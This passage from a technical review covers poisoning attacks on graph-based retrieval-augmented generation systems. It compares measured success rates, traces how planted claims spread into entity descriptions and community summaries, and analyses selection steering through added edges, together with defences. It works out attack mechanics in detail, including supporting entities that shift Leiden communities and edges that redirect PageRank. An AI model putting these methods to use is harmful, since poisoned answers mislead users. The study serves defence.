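| MuSiQue | 88.4% | 57.6% | 59.6% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 61.9% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 56.8% |
| Computer security | 97.4% | 68.4% | 63.2% |

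The attack succeeded less often on the graphs in every comparison, by about 10 to 34 percentage points, but these rates count any wrong answer as a success, and the error rates before the attack are unknown. For three of the four question sets, a language model wrote the questions from chains of relations in GraphRAG's own graph. GraphRAG therefore already held the facts it needed, while the plain store had to find them in separate chunks and may have made more mistakes even without the attack. The settings also list three retrieved items for the plain store and 60 for LightRAG, so five planted passages could have filled the plain store's results. The targeted results can't show whether the graphs resist the attack better, because their PoisonedRAG figures are identical to the untargeted ones.

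The tests by Chen and colleagues are more convincing on this point because they counted an attack as successful only if the system gave the attacker's chosen answer, which ordinary mistakes would rarely match. PoisonedRAG succeeded on about 80% of questions with a text store but on only 11% to 46% with the graph systems. This is good evidence that graphs weaken attacks written for text retrieval.

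Graphs do not always weaken text attacks much. Park, Le and Cooper (2026), in *Hop-Decayed Influence*, ran PoisonedRAG on samples of 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, another benchmark of multi-fact questions. It succeeded on about 80% of questions with GraphRAG and on 81% to 86% with HippoRAG 2. An attack counted as a success only if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one, so earlier mistakes could not inflate the rate. Without a text store for comparison, these figures cannot show how much the graphs helped. HotpotQA was also the easiest of the three benchmarks to poison in the original tests on text, where PoisonedRAG reached 99%.

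### A preregistered test on building rules

On LightRAG, GragPoison beat PoisonedRAG by 15 to 32 points in tests by Liang and colleagues, but by only 1 to 8 points in tests by Park and colleagues. A master's thesis from November 2026 reports the opposite result, contrary to its prediction that the graph attack would win. That prediction and its statistical test were registered before the first attack.

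LightRAG answered from the UK government's Approved Documents, which give guidance on meeting the building regulations, and from a manual that accompanies them. A DeepSeek model extracted the graph and wrote the answers. Most of the 150 questions asked for numbers, such as the minimum width of a staircase. For each question, He recorded the values that a correct answer needed and a false value for the attacker to plant. The attacker could add documents but not change existing ones, and each attack was limited to five passages per question.

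The text attack followed PoisonedRAG by copying the question and then stating the false value in the style of the regulations. The graph attack adapted GragPoison. It used an entity, such as hot water, that also appeared in another part of the rules, and planted a competing relation about where a provision applied. Its passages did not repeat the question. No graph attack could be built for seven targets, and these counted as failures.

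He asked each question three times. An attack on a target counted as successful if at least two of the three answers gave the false value, contained none of the required values and were not refusals. No answer met these conditions in 450 trials without poison, so ordinary mistakes did not inflate the results.

| Result | Text attack | Graph attack |
|---|---|---|
| Targets on which the attack succeeded | 33 of 150 | 22 of 150 |
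| Answers without the true value, first half of the questions | 60% | 52% |
| Answers without the true value, second half | 62% | 50% |

In the last two rows, only the graph attack's figures exclude the seven targets that had no graph attack. Both attacks removed the true value from at least half of the answers, far more often than they replaced it with the attacker's value.

Because both attacks had the same targets, the analysis could compare them question by question. Both succeeded on 13 targets and both failed on 108, and these 121 cases do not show which attack is stronger. Of the other 29, 20 fell only to the text attack and nine only to the graph attack. If the two attacks were equally strong, each of these 29 would be like a coin toss, and the chance of at least 20 going to the text attack would be

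$$p = \sum_{j=20}^{29} \binom{29}{j}\, 0.5^{29} \approx 0.031$$

This result is suggestive, but the thesis had registered seven main tests and, to limit false alarms, required a p-value below 0.0071 from the strongest of them. It had also predicted that the graph attack would be stronger. The result does not support that prediction, and it gives only moderate support to the claim that the text attack is stronger.

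The text attack still led 31 to 22 when the seven targets with missing attacks were excluded, so the missing attacks do not explain the difference. The graph attack also succeeded at retrieval, since its answers cited on average more than 4.8 of the five planted passages.

Retrieval did not limit the text attack either. A single planted passage appeared among the cited references in every answer, yet the attack's success rate in the two halves was only 16% and 11%. With five passages, it rose to 22% and 27%. The extra passages raised the poisoned share of cited references from about 22% to 42%, but they did not push out genuine evidence, because LightRAG could pass up to 20 chunks to the generator.

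### Why the graph attack may have lost

The graph attack in this test lacked GragPoison's most effective claim, that the false relation is more recent than the true one. This claim was left out on purpose, to compare the text and graph routes without the effect of an invented update. The test gives evidence about competing relations without false recency, but it cannot show how well the full GragPoison attack would have worked.

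The strict scoring may also have favoured the text attack. Its passages stated the false value as a rule, while the graph attack made claims about where a rule applied. A generator misled about a rule's scope may leave out the true value without adopting the attacker's number, which does not count as a success. The graph attack did come somewhat closer to the text attack at removing the true value than at replacing it.

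GragPoison is meant to exploit facts that many questions share. Among the 60 targets whose attacked entity was shared with another target, the text attack succeeded on 11 and the graph attack on 9. Among the other 83, the text attack succeeded on 20 and the graph attack on 13. The smaller gap for shared entities fits the theory behind GragPoison, but the numbers are too small to confirm it. The matched budget also did not account for the graph attack's ability to reuse a passage across questions.

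These results come from one language model and two long official documents. Regulations contain many exact values and are worded differently from news or encyclopedia articles. The thesis did not repeat the comparison on its larger collections, where more genuine text would compete with the poison.

The text attack may have done more damage with the graph than without it, the reverse of what Liang and colleagues found. In a later run, he set LightRAG to retrieve chunks by similarity alone, without the graph, and tested the first half of the questions with the text attack's poison still in the store. LightRAG answered 53 of the 75 targeted questions (71%) correctly. In its usual mode, 60% of its answers to the same questions lacked every required value, so at most 40% can have been correct.

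The thesis does not draw that conclusion, because the run without the graph had only one trial per question and was not a matched control. Chance alone seems unlikely to explain the gap of at least 23 questions, since restarting the system in another check changed the outcome of only eight of 72 questions. But the two modes may have given the generator different amounts of genuine evidence. Repeating the comparison with the same number of trials and amount of context in both modes could settle the matter.

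### Three invented amendments

He tested false recency separately. For each of three rules, he planted a passage with a new value, written to look like part of a 2026 "Amendment Booklet". LightRAG answered each question three times from the original collection and three times from a collection of 70 documents that included genuine amendments.

| Rule | True value | Invented value | Answers scored as fully correct |
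|---|---|---|---|
| Longest escape route in a small block of flats | 4.5 m | 3.5 m | 0 of 6 |
| Width of certain escape stairs | 800 mm | 900 mm | 4 of 6 |
| Height of barriers at roof edges | 1,100 mm | 1,000 mm | 6 of 6 |

All 18 answers repeated the invented value and stated that an amendment had replaced the original rule. But because they still mentioned required values, ten were scored as fully correct and eight as partly correct, and none counted as a successful attack. A builder who followed the answers about roof edges would install barriers 10 cm too low.

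Three chosen cases cannot establish a general success rate, but they show a flaw in the scoring, which does not distinguish a value presented as historical from one presented as current. Adding false claims of recency to the graph attack might therefore have misled more readers while lowering its measured success rate. A better scoring rule would check which value the answer presents as current.

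### Factual errors without an attacker

Graphs can also contain errors that no attacker planted. Extraction seems to add few of them. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) examined 6,014 triples that a language model had extracted for research tasks and found problems in 2.4%. Most of these were related to the source but not directly stated in it, and only 0.65% had no basis there. But accurate extraction does not protect against errors in the source, and *Less is More* (2025) notes that triples taken from erroneous documents are not always trustworthy.

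In *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark to test whether a model can still answer correctly when given documents with factual errors. The errors were not designed to get through retrieval or extraction. For each question, GraphRAG built a small graph from the five documents supplied.

| Generator | No documents | Documents as text | Graph, similar prompt | Graph, other prompts |
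|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 93% | 9% | 1% | 3% to 24% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 71% | 11% | 0% to 35% |

The third and fourth columns give the fairest comparison, because the instructions were nearly the same. GPT-4o-mini scored 60 points lower with a graph than with text. It also noticed errors in only 16% of cases with a graph, compared with 77% with text. Even when a prompt encouraging it to use its own knowledge raised detection to 100%, accuracy reached only 35%.

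When questions required facts from several documents without added noise, the graph raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 55% to 84% with the similar prompt, though GPT-4o-mini's fell from 82% to 80%. The experiment does not show why false facts did so much more harm in a graph. One plausible reason is that extraction removes surrounding text that might have helped a model identify them as false.

These results can be consistent with the resistance that Liang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues observed. Their tests added a small amount of poison to a collection of genuine documents, which could supply competing descriptions and well-connected entities. A graph built from five documents, some of them wrong, has far less genuine material to counter an error. Some of the apparent resistance of graphs may come from the other documents in the collection.

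## How a planted claim spreads through entity descriptions and community summaries

Genuine documents can dilute a false claim, but a graph system also copies the claim. In a plain text store, a planted passage usually sits in one chunk, and deleting that chunk removes it. GraphRAG writes the claim into entity descriptions, builds community summaries from those descriptions, and then builds summaries of larger communities from the community summaries. LightRAG writes entity descriptions but no community summaries.

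### Descriptions that outlast their source

Suppose the planted page about the Ostrian florin has survived extraction. Its claim that Marovia has switched to the florin may now appear in the descriptions of Marovia, the florin and the relation between them. A language model has merged the first two descriptions with material from genuine documents, so a sentence about the switch can follow one about the observatory with nothing to show that they came from different authors.

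He found direct evidence that such descriptions can carry a false claim to the generator on their own. The filter against unapproved documents blocked every planted chunk. In one run, none of the 2,876 chunks in the prompts came from the 360 planted documents. The graph attack's success rate fell from 15.7% to 2.3%, but every remaining success came in an answer that cited no planted passage.

For two questions on which the attack had already succeeded, He recorded the full prompt three times each. The false claim appeared in the relation descriptions in all six prompts and in the entity descriptions in four, but never in a chunk. Because He chose only questions on which the attack had worked, these results show that a false claim can enter the prompt through descriptions, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

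The genuine amendment that He left off the approved list better shows how much gets through. Its wording reached the prompt through descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions that He could check, but the chunks contained it in none of the 48 recorded prompts. LightRAG correctly answered 3 of the 20 questions about the amendment without it, 17 with it indexed but filtered, and 16 with it approved. The descriptions alone evidently held enough of the document to answer most questions about it.

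### How Leiden groups entities

GraphRAG next decides which descriptions to summarise together. It uses Leiden, a clustering algorithm that looks for groups of entities with many links inside each group and few between groups. Leiden compares possible groupings by their modularity:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m} \sum_{i,j} \left[ A_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m} \right] \delta(\sigma_i, \sigma_j)$$

Here $m$ is the number of links in the graph, $A_{ij}$ is 1 if entities $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, and $k_i$ is the degree of entity $i$ (its number of links). The last factor is 1 if the two entities are in the same community and 0 otherwise. The fraction inside the brackets is roughly the number of links expected by chance between the two entities, given their degrees. If the links have weights, as in GraphRAG, the weights replace the counts.

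Adding up the terms for each community $c$ gives a form that is easier to use by hand:

$$Q = \sum_c \left[ \frac{L_c}{m} - \left( \frac{D_c}{2m} \right)^2 \right]$$

$L_c$ is the number of links inside the community and $D_c$ is the sum of its members' degrees.

GraphRAG applies Leiden repeatedly, splitting each community into smaller ones until it can split no further. Suppose it has reached a community of nine entities with ten links, each counted once:

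- Marovia has links to the Marovian crown, the Velden Observatory, the Marovian language and Ostria.
- Ostria also has links to the Ostrian florin, its central bank, its finance ministry and the Ostrian language.
- The central bank also has links to the florin and the finance ministry.

The best split puts Marovia with its crown, observatory and language, and puts the other five entities with Ostria. The first group has three internal links and a total degree of 7, and the second has six and 13:

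$$Q = \left[\frac{3}{10} - \left(\frac{7}{20}\right)^2\right] + \left[\frac{6}{10} - \left(\frac{13}{20}\right)^2\right] = 0.355$$

Now the attacker adds the false relation between Marovia and the florin. This relation alone does not move the florin into Marovia's group, because modularity is higher if the florin stays with Ostria (0.281) than if it moves (0.227).

The attacker then adds three supporting entities, as in GragPoison: a currency treaty, a joint currency board and an exchange office. Each has one link to Marovia and one to the florin, which brings the total to 17 links.

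| Entity | Degree before | Degree after | Community before | Community after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marovia | 4 | 8 | Marovia's | Marovia's |
| Marovian crown | 1 | 1 | Marovia's | Marovia's |
| Ostrian florin | 2 | 6 | Ostria's | Marovia's |
| Ostria | 5 | 5 | Ostria's | Ostria's |
| Each supporting entity | none | 2 | none | Marovia's |

The best split now has ten links inside Marovia's group and four inside Ostria's:

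$$Q = \left[\frac{10}{17} - \left(\frac{23}{34}\right)^2\right] + \left[\frac{4}{17} - \left(\frac{11}{34}\right)^2\right] = 0.261$$

If the florin stayed with Ostria and only the supporting entities joined Marovia, the modularity would be 0.206. The florin would have stayed with Ostria if the real documents had linked the two three times instead of once and nothing else had changed.

A third grouping, in which the florin and its three supporting entities form their own community, has a modularity of 0.254, very close to the best. Hossain and Sarıyüce (2026), in *Core-based Hierarchies for Efficient GraphRAG*, argue that near ties like this are typical of knowledge graphs, because most entities have few links and moving them changes the score very little. They state a theorem that the number of nearly optimal groupings grows exponentially with the graph's size. The margin the theorem allows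 looks too small for that, since it covers the modularity lost by moving one or two weakly linked entities, not thousands. The practical problem is still real because, as they point out, clustering the same graph with different random seeds yields different communities, and the system then retrieves different material.

An attacker therefore cannot be sure which community a planted claim will end up in. Untrusted changes to a graph's structure can also affect which records a system retrieves, a problem that *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (2026) identifies in AI agents' memories.

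### From a community to its summary

When GraphRAG summarises one of the smallest communities, it goes through the relations inside it in order of the combined degree of the two entities they join. For each relation, it adds the descriptions of both entities and of the relation itself to the prompt, until the prompt is full. In the example, the order after the attack is:

| Relation in Marovia's community | Combined degree | Planted? |
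|---|---|---|
| Marovia and the florin | 14 | Yes |
| Marovia and each supporting entity | 10 | Yes |
| Marovia and the crown, the observatory or the language | 9 | No |
| The florin and each supporting entity | 8 | Yes |

The false relation comes first, and the true one about the crown comes fifth at best. A prompt with room for only four relations would leave out the true one, although Marovia's own description might still mention the crown. Ostria's summary is also affected, because Ostria and the florin are now in different communities and the true relation between them is on neither community's list.

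For a larger community, GraphRAG uses the individual descriptions if they all fit. If they don't, it replaces the descriptions from one smaller community at a time with that community's summary, starting with the community whose descriptions take up the most space. After the attack, Marovia's community has eight entities and Ostria's has four, so Marovia's descriptions would probably be replaced first. The model would then write about the whole region using Marovia's summary, which gives the florin a prominent place.

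None of the original summaries contained the false claim. After the attack, Marovia's summary probably does, and the larger community's summary may too. This is a prediction based on the rules that Edge and colleagues describe. Liang and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both designed attacks to get poison into community summaries, but neither group counted how many summaries contained it.

The number of questions at risk depends on which community the claim enters. *post-graph-rag* (2026) measured community sizes in a graph of 428 entities from Wikipedia. The largest community held 35% of the entities with a simple clustering method, and 21% or 17% with Leiden, depending on its settings. A summary that covers a third of the graph is relevant to almost any broad question, so the system will usually retrieve it. But *post-graph-rag* summarised only the 12 largest of its 28 communities, so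 if the florin and its supporting entities formed a small community, they might get no summary.

### How summaries launder a claim

A summary can make a false claim look legitimate by separating it from its source and presenting it as part of the collection's overall content. The model that writes the summary receives descriptions, not the documents behind them, so it has no way to detect that the currency treaty and the exchange office appear only on pages that went online last week. A careful reader of the original page might have noticed its unknown author or odd wording, but the summary has the same style throughout.

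Repetition can also look like agreement. If an attacker plants three versions of the claim in separate documents, GraphRAG may extract the relation three times and give it a weight of three, just as it would if three newspapers had reported it. The supporting entities then seem to confirm it. The evidence on repetition is indirect. Liang and colleagues found that planting three versions of the main claim instead of one made GragPoison much more successful, but that more versions, or extra copies of the same text, added little. If apparent agreement were the main cause, more copies should have helped more, so the second and third versions may have worked mainly by making the extractor more likely to pick up the claim.

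GraphRAG also writes its summaries before anyone asks a question, then reuses them. A planted text chunk has to be similar to each question it is meant to affect, but a claim in a summary can reach the generator for any question about that community, even one unrelated to money. Edge and colleagues suggest that people might also browse the summaries to get to know a collection, so a reader could pick up the false claim without asking anything.

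A system could have a model rate the summaries, but the ratings may not reflect how well supported the summaries are. In tests reported in *post-graph-rag*, Llama-3.3-70B rated every community's importance at 8.0. Stronger models used three to six different ratings, but they were also rating importance rather than truth.

### Local search and global search

GraphRAG has two main ways of using this material. Local search, meant for specific questions, collects the entities that match the question, their relations and the related text chunks, then adds the summaries of the communities that contain the most matching entities. For the question about the observatory's country and its currency, it might select the observatory, Marovia, the crown and the florin. The attack increases the number of these in Marovia's community from three to four, so that community's summary ranks even higher. The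 generator's prompt can then contain the false claim as an entity description, a relation, a text chunk and part of a community summary.

Global search is meant for broad questions and works from summaries alone:

1. The system shuffles the summaries from one level of the hierarchy and divides them into batches.
2. For each batch, a language model writes a partial answer and scores its helpfulness from 0 to 100.
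3. The system discards partial answers with a score of 0 and sorts the rest from highest to lowest.
4. It puts as many as will fit into a new prompt, and the model combines them into the final answer.

The model reads every summary at the chosen level in the second step, so a planted claim in one of them does not have to be retrieved by similarity search. It must still appear in a partial answer that scores high enough to be used. Because the score measures helpfulness, it may even favour the attacker. If someone asks how the region's currencies have changed, a summary about a new currency union provides more to report than one about a country that has kept its old currency.

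Most attack studies do not test how a planted claim spreads through entity descriptions and community summaries. Liang and colleagues focused on local search. The planted relation appeared in GraphRAG's reasoning on 91.9% of the MuSiQue questions, but that figure does not show whether it arrived through a summary or by another route.

Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of search and found much lower overall success rates for global search. This may be because global search is worse at specific questions and gives fewer usable answers even without poison. The table therefore shows their results only for questions that the system answered correctly without poison.

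| Questions | PoisonedRAG, local | PoisonedRAG, global | KEPo, local | KEPo, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 37.4% | 11.2% | 59.2% | 35.9% |
| Medicine | 10.6% | 9.1% | 50.5% | 38.4% |
| MuSiQue | 46.4% | 4.7% | 79.6% | 7.0% |

Global search was even harder to poison, especially on MuSiQue. Chen and colleagues explain that global search ranks whole communities by their relevance to the question, and a small amount of planted text does little to change a community's relevance. That explanation fits the simplified version of GraphRAG they used. In the full version, low relevance would matter only when the system combines the partial answers.

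LightRAG has no community summaries, so their results for its global search, where KEPo succeeded on 42.5% of the questions that the system had answered correctly, do not help to settle this. The GraphRAG results are the only direct evidence on community summaries, and they come from questions with one definite wrong answer for the attacker to aim at. A question about a collection's main themes has no such answer, so a planted claim could change the emphasis of the reply or add a false example without being counted as a success under this kind of scoring.

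### Damage to questions that nobody targeted

If GraphRAG uses the same descriptions and summaries to answer many questions, an attack on one question might also damage the answers to others. The evidence for this is inconclusive. Liang and colleagues asked GraphRAG randomly chosen untargeted questions before and after their attacks and compared key phrases in the answers. They found no damage in any setting.

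He's test of the text attack on LightRAG found a small drop in accuracy on untargeted questions, which could be due to chance. The experiment poisoned one half of the 150 questions at a time and measured accuracy on the other half. Over both halves, accuracy was 4.0 percentage points lower than without poison, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 9.1 points to a gain of 0.7. Thirteen answers went from right to wrong and 7 from wrong to right. If poison had no effect, a split at least this uneven in the harmful direction would still occur about 13% of the time. In a smaller test without the graph, four untargeted answers got worse and two got better, which is too few to tell whether the graph makes poison more likely to affect untargeted questions.

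Both tests checked for spillover where it is least likely. A random question seldom concerns the same entities as the poison. He also kept related questions in the same half, so the untargeted questions shared no provision of the building rules with the targeted ones. This made them a clean control group but excluded questions about the facts most closely related to the poisoned ones.

In the running example, people who ask what a hotel costs in Marovia or which bank sets interest rates there are most at risk, because the answers would draw on the same descriptions. Questions that depend on a relation poisoned by GragPoison should be equally exposed whether or not the attacker targeted them. An experiment to measure this would have to choose its untargeted questions by how close they are to the poison in the graph.

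Wen and colleagues' universal attack roughly halved accuracy in both systems. They spread their edits through the text to cause such widespread damage, so their result does not show how far a single planted claim spreads.

### Removing a claim from the graph

Deleting a planted document is only the first step in removing its effects. The attack studies offer little guidance on the remaining steps because the researchers avoided having to clean a poisoned index. One researcher ran each attack on a separate copy of the index and left the clean one untouched. Liang and colleagues built a new graph for each collection size they tested, and they write that GraphRAG needs complete re-indexing whenever the documents change.

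An operator who wanted to avoid a full rebuild would have to retrace the path of the claim. Going by how GraphRAG builds its index, that means the following:

1. Delete the planted document and its chunks.
2. Delete the entities and relations that came only from that document, and reduce the weights of any genuine relations it repeated.
3. Rewrite every merged description that drew on the document, using only the genuine descriptions that went into it.
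4. Run Leiden again on the corrected graph.
5. Rewrite the summary of every community whose members or descriptions have changed, and of every larger community that contains it.
6. Compute new embeddings for all the rewritten text.

The fourth and fifth steps don't apply to LightRAG, but the operator would still have to correct the search keys of the affected relations, because those keys can include themes taken from the planted text.

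The second and third steps require a record of which documents contributed to each entity and relation, and the descriptions in He's system had no such record. The text attack on that system added 7,186 relations that came entirely from planted passages. An operator could simply delete these, but would have to rewrite the description of a genuine relation if it includes part of a planted passage. Deleting the false sentence may not be enough if the model reworded the text around it. Without source records, the safest course is to restore a copy of the index from before the attack and add the later genuine documents again.

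Partial cleaning can leave the attack's structure in place. Suppose the operator of the example graph deletes the false relation between Marovia and the florin but overlooks the supporting entities. The best grouping then puts the florin in a community with the treaty, the currency board and the exchange office, rather than back in Ostria's community, and a summary of that new community would still describe a currency union that does not exist. The florin returns to Ostria's community only if the operator also deletes at least two of the three supporting entities.

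Faster clustering shortens the fourth step. *Maintaining Leiden Communities in Large Dynamic Graphs* (2026) presents a method that updates communities as a graph changes. In a test with GraphRAG, it was 56.1 times faster than the method it replaced. A language model still has to rewrite the affected summaries, and the operator then has to check that the claim is gone. Leiden's near ties make that check harder because a rebuild can rearrange communities that never contained poison, so their summaries change for harmless reasons.

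Hossain and Sarıyüce propose replacing Leiden with a method that always gives the same result for the same graph. It looks for k-cores, which are connected groups in which every entity has at least $k$ links to other members. With reproducible communities, an operator could more easily compare the summaries from before and after a clean-up. The attack would still work. In the example graph, the 2-core before the attack consists of Ostria, the florin, the central bank and the finance ministry. The planted links add Marovia and the three supporting entities, but not the Marovian crown, which has only one link.

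## Changing which genuine records are retrieved

An attacker can mislead a generator without showing it anything false, by changing which genuine material the system selects. Fei and colleagues call this selection steering in *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory*. In their example, several AI agents share a memory, and one has to transfer money to whichever of two authors was born first. An attacker compromises another agent and uses it to add six edges to the memory's graph, without forging, editing or deleting any passage. The new edges push a genuine but irrelevant passage about Chris Evans to the top of the results, and the first agent pays the wrong author.

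The attack exploits a difference between records and edges. Records are the passages, conversation turns or facts that the generator reads. Edges link records and entities. The system uses edges to decide which records to fetch, but it may never pass the edges to the generator. Fei and colleagues assume that several people or programs can write to the graph, each under its own name. The attacker is one of these writers, can read the graph, and has some idea which entities the victim's questions will mention.

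### Personalized PageRank

HippoRAG 2 keeps passages and the entities they mention in one graph and ranks the passages by Personalized PageRank. The algorithm simulates a walker who starts at the entities in the question, called seeds. At each step, the walker jumps back to a starting point with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise follows a random edge, favouring edges with more weight. The share of time that the walker spends at a node in the long run is the node's mass:

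$$\pi = \alpha r + (1-\alpha)P^{\top}\pi$$

Here $\pi$ lists the masses, $r$ gives the chance of restarting at each node, and $P$ gives the chance of each step between nodes. HippoRAG 2 uses $\alpha = 0.5$ and passes the five passages with the most mass to the generator. It also lets some walks restart at passages whose text resembles the question.

For the question about the Velden Observatory's country and its currency, the walker would often go from the observatory to Marovia and then to passages about the crown. The system can therefore find those passages even if they never mention the observatory.

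### When a new edge changes the selection

A new edge creates no mass. It diverts some of the mass that was leaving the seed along other edges. If an attacker adds an edge of weight $W$ from each seed $s$ to one record, the record gains approximately

$$\kappa(W) = (1-\alpha)\sum_s \pi(s)\,\frac{W}{W + \mathrm{str}(s)}$$

where $\pi(s)$ is the seed's mass and $\mathrm{str}(s)$ is the total weight of the edges it already had. Fei and colleagues derive a flip condition from this. The record $w$ enters the selection when

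$$\pi(w) + \kappa(W) > m_k$$

where $m_k$ is the mass of the last selected record. In other words, the gain has to exceed the record's gap to the cut-off.

Suppose there is one seed, with a mass of 0.3 and existing edges that weigh 4 in total. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a new edge of weight 1 from the seed to a record moves $0.5 \times 0.3 \times 1/5 = 0.03$ of mass to that record. A record that had a mass of 0.02 now has 0.05 and passes a cut-off of 0.04. A heavier edge moves more, but never more than $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$, so a new edge from this seed cannot lift a record that is more than 0.15 below the cut-off past it.

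The diverted mass comes from the seed's other neighbours. If the seed had four edges of weight 1, each neighbour loses about 0.0075. If the last selected record is one of those neighbours, it falls from 0.04 to 0.0325, which makes it easier to displace. The full condition includes these losses.

The calculation uses only the unattacked graph, so an operator can work out in advance which questions are at risk. Fei and colleagues tested this by recording their predictions for a new graph before attacking it. With edges of weight 1, they predicted that 34.2% of selections would change, and 35.5% did. The predictions had an AUC of 0.99, meaning that in 99% of pairs of one changed and one unchanged selection, the changed one had the higher predicted risk.

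On four other graphs, six edges with weights of at most 1 changed 32% to 50% of the selections that HippoRAG 2 made through its graph. When a question matches no entity, the system uses similarity search instead, which the edges cannot affect.

HippoRAG 2 accepts only text from its users, so the researchers had to insert these edges themselves. They also tested a more realistic attack on 200 questions, in which the attacker adds one short passage per seed and the system's extractor turns it into edges. In 36.5% of cases, the selection changed but included none of the attacker's passages. Similar passages about unrelated entities did not change the selection.

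### How often the answers go wrong

Changing which records are retrieved often does no harm. In one HotpotQA example, the attacker's chosen record entered the results in fifth place while the correct one stayed first. When an agent used HippoRAG 2 to decide who should receive a payment, the edges misdirected 22 of the 499 transfers it had previously made correctly. In the shared memory with the two authors, they misdirected 14 of 132. The attack through text alone made 8 of 140 correct answers wrong.

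Steering did much more damage in Graphiti, the agent memory that tracks how facts change. One of its ranking options favours facts mentioned in more conversation turns, and submitting an exact copy of a stored fact counts as another mention. The attacker resubmitted a median of five of the victim's own facts, which pushed the correct fact out of the top ten on 83% of questions. Of 66 previously correct answers, 70% became wrong, compared with 2% after harmless additions. These answers come from the 162 of 430 questions on which ten resubmissions were enough for the attack, so the rate for all questions would be lower.

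Graphiti also marks a fact as expired when a later turn contradicts it. One contradicting turn from the other speaker expired the correct fact for 158 of 187 targets. An application that searched only valid facts then got 64% of its previously correct answers wrong, even though a filter had removed every fact the attacker supported. Filtering out a false update does not restore a true fact that the system has already expired because of it.

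### The same condition for communities

For systems that use Leiden clustering, which groups closely linked entities, the score at stake is modularity rather than walk mass. Fei and colleagues calculate how moving an entity into another community $B$ changes the modularity once an attacker has added $W$ edges between the two:

$$\Delta Q = \frac{b - a + W}{M} - \frac{(d + W)(D_B - D_A + W)}{2M^2}$$

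Here $M$ is the number of edges in the graph after the attack. Before the attack, the entity has degree $d$, with $a$ edges to its current community and $b$ edges to $B$, and $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the total degrees of the rest of its community and of $B$. The entity becomes movable at the smallest $W$ that makes the expression positive, unless merging the two communities becomes favorable at a smaller $W$.

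In the earlier example graph, the Ostrian florin has two edges, both to Ostria's community. With one added edge to Marovia's community, the change is −0.054, so the florin stays in Ostria's community. With two, the change is +0.028, so the florin moves to Marovia's community, and the attacker does not need any supporting entities.

On two graphs extracted by Graphiti, the median threshold was at most two edges. No entity moved when the attacker added less than a quarter of its threshold, and 99.9% moved when the attacker added at least the threshold but less than twice that number. Ordinary conversation could also move an entity. One speaker's remark, "Apparently Prius and cabin go hand in hand now", moved the Prius from a community of 60 entities to a community of three, and a question about the other speaker's car then retrieved the wrong summary.

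The effect on answers was too small to detect. Six edges cut the share of questions for which the system showed the right community from 84.5% to 51.3%, but accuracy fell only from 10.7% to 10.4%. Accuracy could hardly have fallen much in this test because the system answered so few questions correctly to begin with.

### Which systems are exposed

Fei and colleagues read the code of ten selection methods and classified each as exposed or not. A method is exposed if added edges can raise a record's score without limit or bring in new candidates. If the content alone determines the candidates and the graph adds only a small, bounded bonus, an attacker can at most reorder records with nearly equal scores. Their tests agreed with the classification for all ten methods.

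| System | Exposed | Not exposed |
|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG 2 | Personalized PageRank | Similarity search when no entity matches |
| Graphiti | Ranking by number of mentions | Ranking by distance from the user; combined keyword and similarity ranking |
| Mem0 | Search of stored relations | Search by embedding |
| GraphRAG | Leiden communities; relation counts in local search | None |
| LightRAG | None | Chunks linked to matching entities |

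GraphRAG's local search ranks an entity's chunks by how many of its relations cite them. Adding a single relation brought a wrong chunk into the prompt on 63% of questions. LightRAG resists this kind of steering, but experiments by He showed that it is still vulnerable to planted passages.

### Why checking authors fails

Filters on document sources check who supplied each retrieved record. In this attack every record passes, because the victim or someone the victim trusts wrote it. The filter does not check the edges that made the record rank at the top.

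Flagging the attacker's edges and discarding any selected record near them can make retrieval worse. Fei and colleagues tested this defence on long conversations between two people, with one speaker as the attacker. Without a defence, the correct record stayed among the top five on 50% of attacked questions. When the system discarded records within two hops of a flagged edge, the correct record stayed there on only 17%.

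The attacker's edges start at the entities in the victim's question, so the correct records are also close to those edges. If an edge runs from the Velden Observatory to an irrelevant passage, the filter also discards the genuine passage that places the observatory in Marovia. A narrower filter that discarded only the records the edges touched recovered about half of the loss from this attack, but it did nothing against edges that pointed to entities instead of records.

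### The own-records rule

Fei and colleagues propose an own-records rule that applies before the selection. When the system searches for one party, it counts an edge written by anyone else only if the edge touches one of that writer's own records. In the example with the two authors, the six edges touch only other people's records, so the search ignores them, and all the records stay available.

The rule also needs two restrictions on where walks restart. Someone else's passage may gain mass by resembling the question but may not pass that mass on, and extra passages that name a seed may not reduce the restart weight of the victim's own passages. Without these restrictions, an attacker who added five passages per seed changed 51.5% of selections without being detected, compared with 32.0% with no defence. The complete rule reduced undetected changes to 5.0% of selections.

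The rule comes with a guarantee for PageRank. Let $A$ be the attacker's records that touch the added edges, and let $\omega$ and $\omega'$ be the victim's walk before and after the attack, leaving out walks that restart at the attacker's records. If the restart weights stay the same, the total change on everyone else's records is limited to

$$\|\omega' - \omega\|_1 \leq \frac{2}{\alpha}\bigl(\omega(A) + \omega'(A)\bigr)$$

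Suppose the attacker's records hold a mass of 0.001 both before and after. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the total change is at most $4 \times 0.002 = 0.008$, so the attacker cannot swap two of the victim's records whose masses differ by 0.01.

With the rule, the correct record stayed in the top five for about 59% of attacked questions on the two-person conversations, almost exactly as often as when the researchers deleted the attack edges by hand. Without an attack, the rule did not measurably reduce the share of relevant records the system found, whereas refusing everything the other speaker wrote lowered it by 17.9 percentage points. The rule also prevented every misdirected payment and all but one of the wrong answers from repeated facts in Graphiti.

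The rule lost up to 3.2 points where the victim depended more on other people's edges. The loss was larger with Leiden. Even without an attack, the share of questions for which the system showed the right community fell from 84.5% to 71.0%, although the drop in accuracy was within the margin of error. A community-based system also has to cluster the graph and write summaries separately for each party, while HippoRAG 2 needs only about 0.05 seconds more per question.

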